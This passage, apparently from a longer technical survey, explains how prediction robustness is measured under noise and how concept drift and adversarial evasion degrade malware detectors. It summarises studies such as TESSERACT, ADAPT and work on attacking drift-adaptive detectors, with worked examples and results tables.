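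The shape of the decision boundary also affects how often random errors change a prediction. Suppose a prediction depends on two features, and crossing either one's cutoff changes it. If one feature is one standard deviation from its cutoff and the other is much farther from its own, a random error changes the prediction 16% of the time. If both are one standard deviation away, the figure is 29%, even though the nearest adversarial example is equally far away in both cases. Ford and colleagues' formula links this distance to the error rate in noise, but it assumes a flat boundary and equally strong noise in every direction.

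Scher and Trügler instead describe the errors that could plausibly affect each input, draw thousands of them at random, and count how often the prediction changes. They tested this on a network that predicts poor visibility at Graz airport from ten weather variables, using a dataset that includes uncertainty estimates for each hour. For many of the hours in the dataset, the prediction almost never changed, and it didn't change in more than half of the draws for any hour. The distance to the nearest adversarial example could not have shown how often the prediction changes, and on two simpler datasets it ranked the robustness of some predictions differently than this method did.

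They say the method works only for inputs with few features, because a large space needs too many samples. This seems too pessimistic about the sampling, since with 10,000 draws an estimated probability of 1% is typically off by about 0.1 percentage points, whether the input has ten features or ten thousand. Describing realistically how errors might occur together across ten thousand pixels is much harder. The method measures whether a prediction changes, regardless of whether it was correct.

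*Quantifying probabilistic robustness of tree-based classifiers against natural distortions* (2022) points out that a benchmark measures how often a model errs over a whole test set. A corruption score therefore doesn't give the probability of failure for a single input. A model with 90% accuracy under noise might fail on 10% of the noisy copies of each photograph, or it might fail on all the copies of some photographs and none of the others.

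### What a robustness score supports

A robustness score measures how one model performs under the alterations in the test. A bad score is often more informative than a good one. If artificial snow is a fair imitation and people can still recognise the objects, a model that fails has a weakness that real snow may expose. A good score rules out only the failures that the test could have produced. ImageNet-C, for example, doesn't test whether a model fails to recognise a bird against the wrong background.

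A developer needs evidence that scores on a synthetic test predict performance under natural change before relying on them for that purpose. With a dozen older models and one labelled set of naturally shifted data, the developer can check this by calculating each model's effective robustness on both the synthetic test and the natural data. If the two are correlated across the models, the synthetic test provides information that ordinary accuracy doesn't, and it may help in choosing among new models of the same kind. If they aren't, ordinary accuracy or accuracy on the shifted data is a better basis for choosing.

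These image scores don't indicate how well a model will handle concept drift, because corruption benchmarks keep the original labels and the natural image sets that Taori and colleagues used show objects whose names haven't changed.

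## When attackers cause the drift: malware detection

A malware detector is a classifier that decides whether a program is malicious (malware) or legitimate (goodware). Many detectors use features that they can read without running the program, such as the permissions an Android app requests. Malware authors change their programs to avoid detection. Enough of these changes can alter the whole population of malware, so they can be both an attack and a cause of drift.

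### How individual evasions become drift

In an invented example, 100 of every 1,000 new apps are malware. A certain pattern appears in 90 of the 100 malware apps and 45 of the 900 goodware apps, and a detector flags every app that has it. The table shows how the detector performs when malware authors remove the pattern, or when legitimate developers start using it for their own reasons. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged apps that are malware) and recall (the share of malware flagged) as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

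| Situation | Malware with the pattern | Goodware with the pattern | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90 | 45 | 67% | 90% | 0.77 |
| One malware app loses the pattern | 89 | 45 | 66% | 89% | 0.76 |
| Sixty malware apps lose it | 30 | 45 | 40% | 30% | 0.34 |
| More goodware uses it | 90 | 180 | 33% | 90% | 0.49 |

The single altered app is an adversarial example. It gets past this detector but leaves the population almost unchanged, and a detector that uses different features may still catch it. After sixty such changes, most apps with the pattern are goodware, so the best classification for them has changed. This is concept drift, and it harms every detector that relies on the pattern, including those that nobody has tried to evade.

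The altered apps are valid inputs. An overstated income misdescribes the applicant, whereas the detector receives the program itself, which is still malware.

Malware also drifts for reasons other than evasion. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (Kalný, Jureček and Stamp, 2026) describes two: malware authors fix bugs and add functions, as other programmers do, and new compilers and libraries change the resulting files. Goodware changes too, as developers add functions and Android's programming interfaces change. But an earlier study of Android apps, cited by Kalný and colleagues, found that goodware contributed very little to the decline in detectors' performance.

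A detector's decline over time doesn't measure how much evasion has occurred. Nor does it measure concept drift in the narrow sense, since a new malware family may have features absent from the training data. Security researchers commonly call all of these shifts concept drift because they are hard to separate in a finite sample.

### Why random splits overstate performance

Developers often test detectors by ten-fold cross-validation. They divide the data at random into ten parts, train on nine, test on the tenth, and repeat until every part has served as the test set. With malware, this lets the detector train on programs newer than some of those it is tested on. Malware comes in families of closely related programs, and a random split usually puts at least one member of each family in the training data. In real use, the detector must classify programs from families that didn't exist when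 it was trained.

*TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) measured the effect on two published detectors, using 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malware. Drebin is a linear classifier that uses features such as permissions, and MaMaDroid is a random forest that uses the order in which an app's functions call one another. In cross-validation, their F1 scores were 0.91 and 0.83. Training them on apps from 2014 and testing them on later ones lowered the scores to 0.58 and 0.32.

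Pendlebury and colleagues propose three constraints on such tests:

1. Every training app must be older than every test app.
2. Within each test period, the malware and the goodware must come from the same dates.
3. The share of malware in the test data must be realistic, which they put at about 10% for Android.

The second constraint prevents a detector from learning to tell old apps from new ones. If all the malware predates a new Android function, for example, that function is a reliable but useless sign of goodware. Breaking this constraint raised Drebin's score from 0.58 to 0.77.

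The third constraint matters because precision depends on how common malware is. The invented detector originally flags 90% of malware and 5% of goodware. If 900 of the 1,000 test apps were malware instead of 100, it would flag 810 malware apps and only 5 goodware apps, and its F1 would rise from 0.77 to 0.94 with no change to the detector. This effect can hide drift completely. With 90% malware in both the training and test data, Drebin and MaMaDroid scored 0.94 and 0.96 even when the data was split in time order.

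#### Measuring decline over time

To compare detectors that decline at different rates, Pendlebury and colleagues calculate the area under time (AUT). If f(k) is the detector's score in month k and there are N test months, then

AUT = 1/(N − 1) × Σ [f(k) + f(k + 1)]/2

where the sum runs from k = 1 to N − 1. Monthly scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 give an AUT of 0.7. The measure rewards a high level of performance instead of a small drop, so a useless but stable detector scores badly. It doesn't show the course of the decline, however, and a detector that stayed at 0.7 throughout would get the same AUT.

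Over the 24 test months, Drebin had an AUT of 0.58, MaMaDroid 0.32, and a neural network using Drebin's features 0.64. Drebin outperformed the network for the first few months, so the better choice depended on how long the user would go without retraining.

#### A longer test

Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024), who include all five original researchers, repeated the work in an extended version of *TESSERACT* with 259,230 apps from 2014 to 2018. They again trained on apps from 2014. Drebin's F1 was 0.85 in cross-validation and 0.47 when tested in time order, and the neural network's was 0.84 and 0.36. The main result therefore held on a larger dataset, although a replication by an unconnected team would have been a more independent check.

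The neural network's advantage did not last. The table gives the AUT for each year after training.

| Detector | First year | Second year | Third year | Fourth year | All four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Neural network | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.49 |

This time, mixing the dates of malware and goodware lowered Drebin's F1 to 0.30 instead of raising it, so this mistake can make a detector look either better or worse than it is.

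Kan and colleagues found less drift in other kinds of file. A detector for Windows programs had an AUT of 0.80 over 21 months, and one for PDF documents had 0.97 over ten weeks. They suggest that Windows and the PDF format change more slowly than Android. But ten weeks is short, and Windows programs were counted as malware only if at least 40 antivirus engines had flagged them. This rule probably excluded some of the newest malware, which fewer engines recognise.

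### The cost of staying current

Retraining every month on all the new apps raised the four-year AUT to 0.79 for Drebin and 0.82 for the neural network, but it required 201,490 new labels. Kan and colleagues cite an estimate that an average company can label 80 programs a day by hand. At that rate, the labeling would take almost seven years.

Active learning requires less labelling because analysts label only the apps about which the detector is least certain. Labelling 1% of the apps each month, or 1,993 in total, raised the AUT from 0.50 to 0.63 for Drebin and from 0.49 to 0.65 for the network. This labelling would have taken about 25 days and achieved close to half of the possible improvement.

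#### Adapting without new labels

In *ADAPT*, Alam, Piplai and Rastogi (2025) try to avoid the need for new labels by using pseudo-labels, which are the detector's own confident predictions. Each month, the detector classifies the new programs, adds those it is confident about to its training data, and retrains. The risk is that it trains on its own mistakes and becomes more confident in them.

ADAPT has separate confidence thresholds for malware and goodware, because detectors tend to lose more confidence on malware as it changes. Each threshold moves with the average confidence of that month's predictions for its class:

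new threshold = λ × average confidence + (1 − λ) × base threshold

If the base threshold for malware is 0.70, the average confidence is 0.60 and λ is 0.5, the new threshold is 0.65. On one Android dataset, the best base thresholds were 0.63 to 0.70 for malware and 0.96 to 0.98 for goodware. The goodware threshold is higher because attackers may build malware to look harmless, while legitimate developers have no reason to make their apps look malicious. The method therefore accepts a program as goodware only when the detector is nearly certain.

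The method also creates extra training records by swapping some feature values between programs of the same class and by blending pairs of records along with their labels. Blending makes the detector's confidence a better guide to whether its classification is correct.

The table shows average monthly F1 scores for XGBoost, a classifier that combines many decision trees.

| Data | No updates | ADAPT | Retrained with true labels |
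|---|---|---|---|
| Android apps, 2019–2021 | 0.449 | 0.571 | 0.683 |
| Android apps, 2012–2018 | 0.665 | 0.732 | 0.855 |
| Windows programs, 2019–2020 | 0.992 | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| Windows programs, 2018 | 0.923 | 0.935 | 0.931 |
| PDF documents, 2012 | 0.979 | 0.986 | 0.992 |

ADAPT helped most on the Android data, which drifted most, but it closed only about a third to a half of the gap between never updating the model and updating it with true labels. On the 2012–2018 apps, it cut the share of malware that XGBoost missed from 42.7% to 22.2%, while false alarms rose from 0.97% to 2.26% of goodware. Goodware was over twelve times as common as malware in that test, so the detector raised about 2,300 more false alarms while catching roughly 2,800 more malicious apps. ADAPT slightly lowered the scores of a random forest on both Windows datasets and of a neural network on the PDF documents.

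A few true labels raised scores more than many pseudo-labels did. When analysts labelled the 50 least certain apps each month, XGBoost scored 0.813 on the 2019–2021 apps without ADAPT and 0.817 with it. Both scores are well above the 0.683 in the table, so retraining with true labels isn't an upper limit here. The researchers tuned the models separately for the two experiments, which may explain part of the difference.

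Alam and colleagues acknowledge that ADAPT doesn't protect against evasion or data poisoning. If the detector labels a malicious program as goodware with high confidence, the program enters the training data with that wrong label, and the next version of the detector is trained on it. An attacker could exploit this.

### Attacking a detector that adapts

Li, Akil and Bertino (April 2026) tested drift and attacks together in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* They studied AdvDA, a detector that converts each Windows program into an image and classifies it with a neural network first trained on ordinary photographs. AdvDA adapts to drift by learning internal features that look the same in old and new programs. A second network learns to tell the two periods apart, and the detector learns to prevent this while still separating malware from goodware. The "Adv" stands for "adversarial"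 and refers to the opposition between the two networks, not to an attacker.

The malware came from the MB-24+ dataset and dates from March to December 2024, excluding June. Each month's malware belonged to between 81 and 126 families, and 27% to 50% of those families had not appeared in the preceding month of data. The researchers trained the detector on programs from March to May plus 500 labelled programs from one later month, then tested it on the month after that. They did this five times, first adding programs from July and testing on August, and finally adding programs from November and testing on December. The 16,000 goodware files had no dates, so the experiment includes drift only in malware.

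The feature-level attacks used projected gradient descent to change the image's pixels, and the attacker had full knowledge of the detector. The altered image might not correspond to a working program. The file-level attacks changed the program itself but kept it working, and the attacker could see only the detector's score.

Li and colleagues compared nine configurations: the undefended detector, six versions with adversarial training against feature-level changes, and two with adversarial training against file-level changes. The six feature-level versions differed in whether and how training altered the old programs as well as the new ones, and in whether each pixel could change by up to 2 or up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps. The table shows five of the nine configurations. The attack columns give the share of initially detected malware that evaded the detector after an attack, and the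 last column gives the share of unaltered malware that the detector found.

| Training included | Feature-level attack (8 steps) | File-level attack | Unaltered malware found |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% |
| 2-step feature changes, old and new programs | 75.9% | 13.8% | 66.6% |
| 8-step feature changes, old and new programs | 12.1% | 10.2% | 57.5% |
| File changes, new programs only | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% |
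| File changes, old and new programs | 100% | 3.2% | 31.3% |

Training against one kind of attack gave little or no protection against the other. The detectors trained on file-level changes failed against every feature-level attack. Those trained on feature-level changes missed 10.2% to 15.0% of file-level attacks, while the undefended detector missed 12.9%. These differences are probably noise, since the rates varied by around ten percentage points from month to month.

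The effect of altering old programs during training also depended on the type of attack. Attacks using 2-step feature changes succeeded 28.6% of the time when training altered only new programs, but 3.2% when it altered old ones too. For file-level changes, including the old programs reduced the attack success rate by only two percentage points, lowered the detection of unaltered malware from 70.0% to 31.3%, and increased the time for each monthly update from 0.76 to 18.4 hours. Li and colleagues suggest that feature-level changes spread over the whole image and follow patterns that recur across programs, whereas file-level changes are local and specific to each program. They didn't test this explanation separately.

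The 3.2% in the last row makes that detector look safer than it is. The detector already misses 69% of malware, so an attacker would seldom need to alter anything to get past it. To compare the detectors fairly, the researchers attacked only malware that all nine configurations had detected, which left between 54 and 541 programs per test. These were the easiest programs to recognise, so the true attack success rates may be higher.

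Li and colleagues conclude that adversarial training designed for image recognition doesn't carry over to malware. This holds for file-level attacks, the ones that produce working malware. Against the pixel changes it was designed for, the training worked about as expected from results on photographs, including the loss of accuracy on unmodified inputs. It failed against file-level attacks because malware authors aren't limited to changing pixels by a few brightness steps.

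The undefended detector unexpectedly resisted file-level attacks. The same attack succeeded more than 90% of the time against an older detector that reads the file's bytes directly and doesn't adapt to drift. Li and colleagues attribute the resistance to both the image network and the features that AdvDA learns while adapting. The two detectors differ in both respects, so the comparison can't show that adaptation contributed.

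### Hardening and updating as separate tasks

AdvDA was updated for every test, but small feature-level changes still defeated it every time. Keeping a detector up to date therefore doesn't secure it. An update helps the detector recognize recent malware, but an attacker who can query or inspect the new version can search for its errors. Attackers may also try to avoid triggering defenders' drift monitors.

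Hardening a detector doesn't help it keep up with new malware either. On average, none of the eight hardened versions found more of the following month's unaltered malware than the undefended one. Adversarial training prepares a detector for altered versions of programs it has already seen, but much of the drift in MB-24+ came from new malware families. The experiment didn't include a hardened detector that went without updates, so how quickly one would decline is unknown.

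Hardening could help with drift if the training attacks resembled what malware authors do next. In the invented example, a detector trained not to rely on the pattern would have lost less performance when sixty apps dropped it. *Counteracting Concept Drift by Learning with Future Malware Predictions* (2024) applies this idea by training detectors on artificial malware from a generative network. This improved detection only slightly on a public dataset of Windows programs, but on a company's internal data the detection rate rose by up to 10% in some cases. The paper also describes earlier work on email spam in which a classifier trained on predicted future attacks withstood drift much better.

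Li and colleagues propose running two detectors, one hardened against each kind of attack, and flagging any program that either detector flags. They haven't tested this. If each detector raises false alarms on 1% of goodware, the pair could raise them on up to 2%, and both would still need new labels every month.
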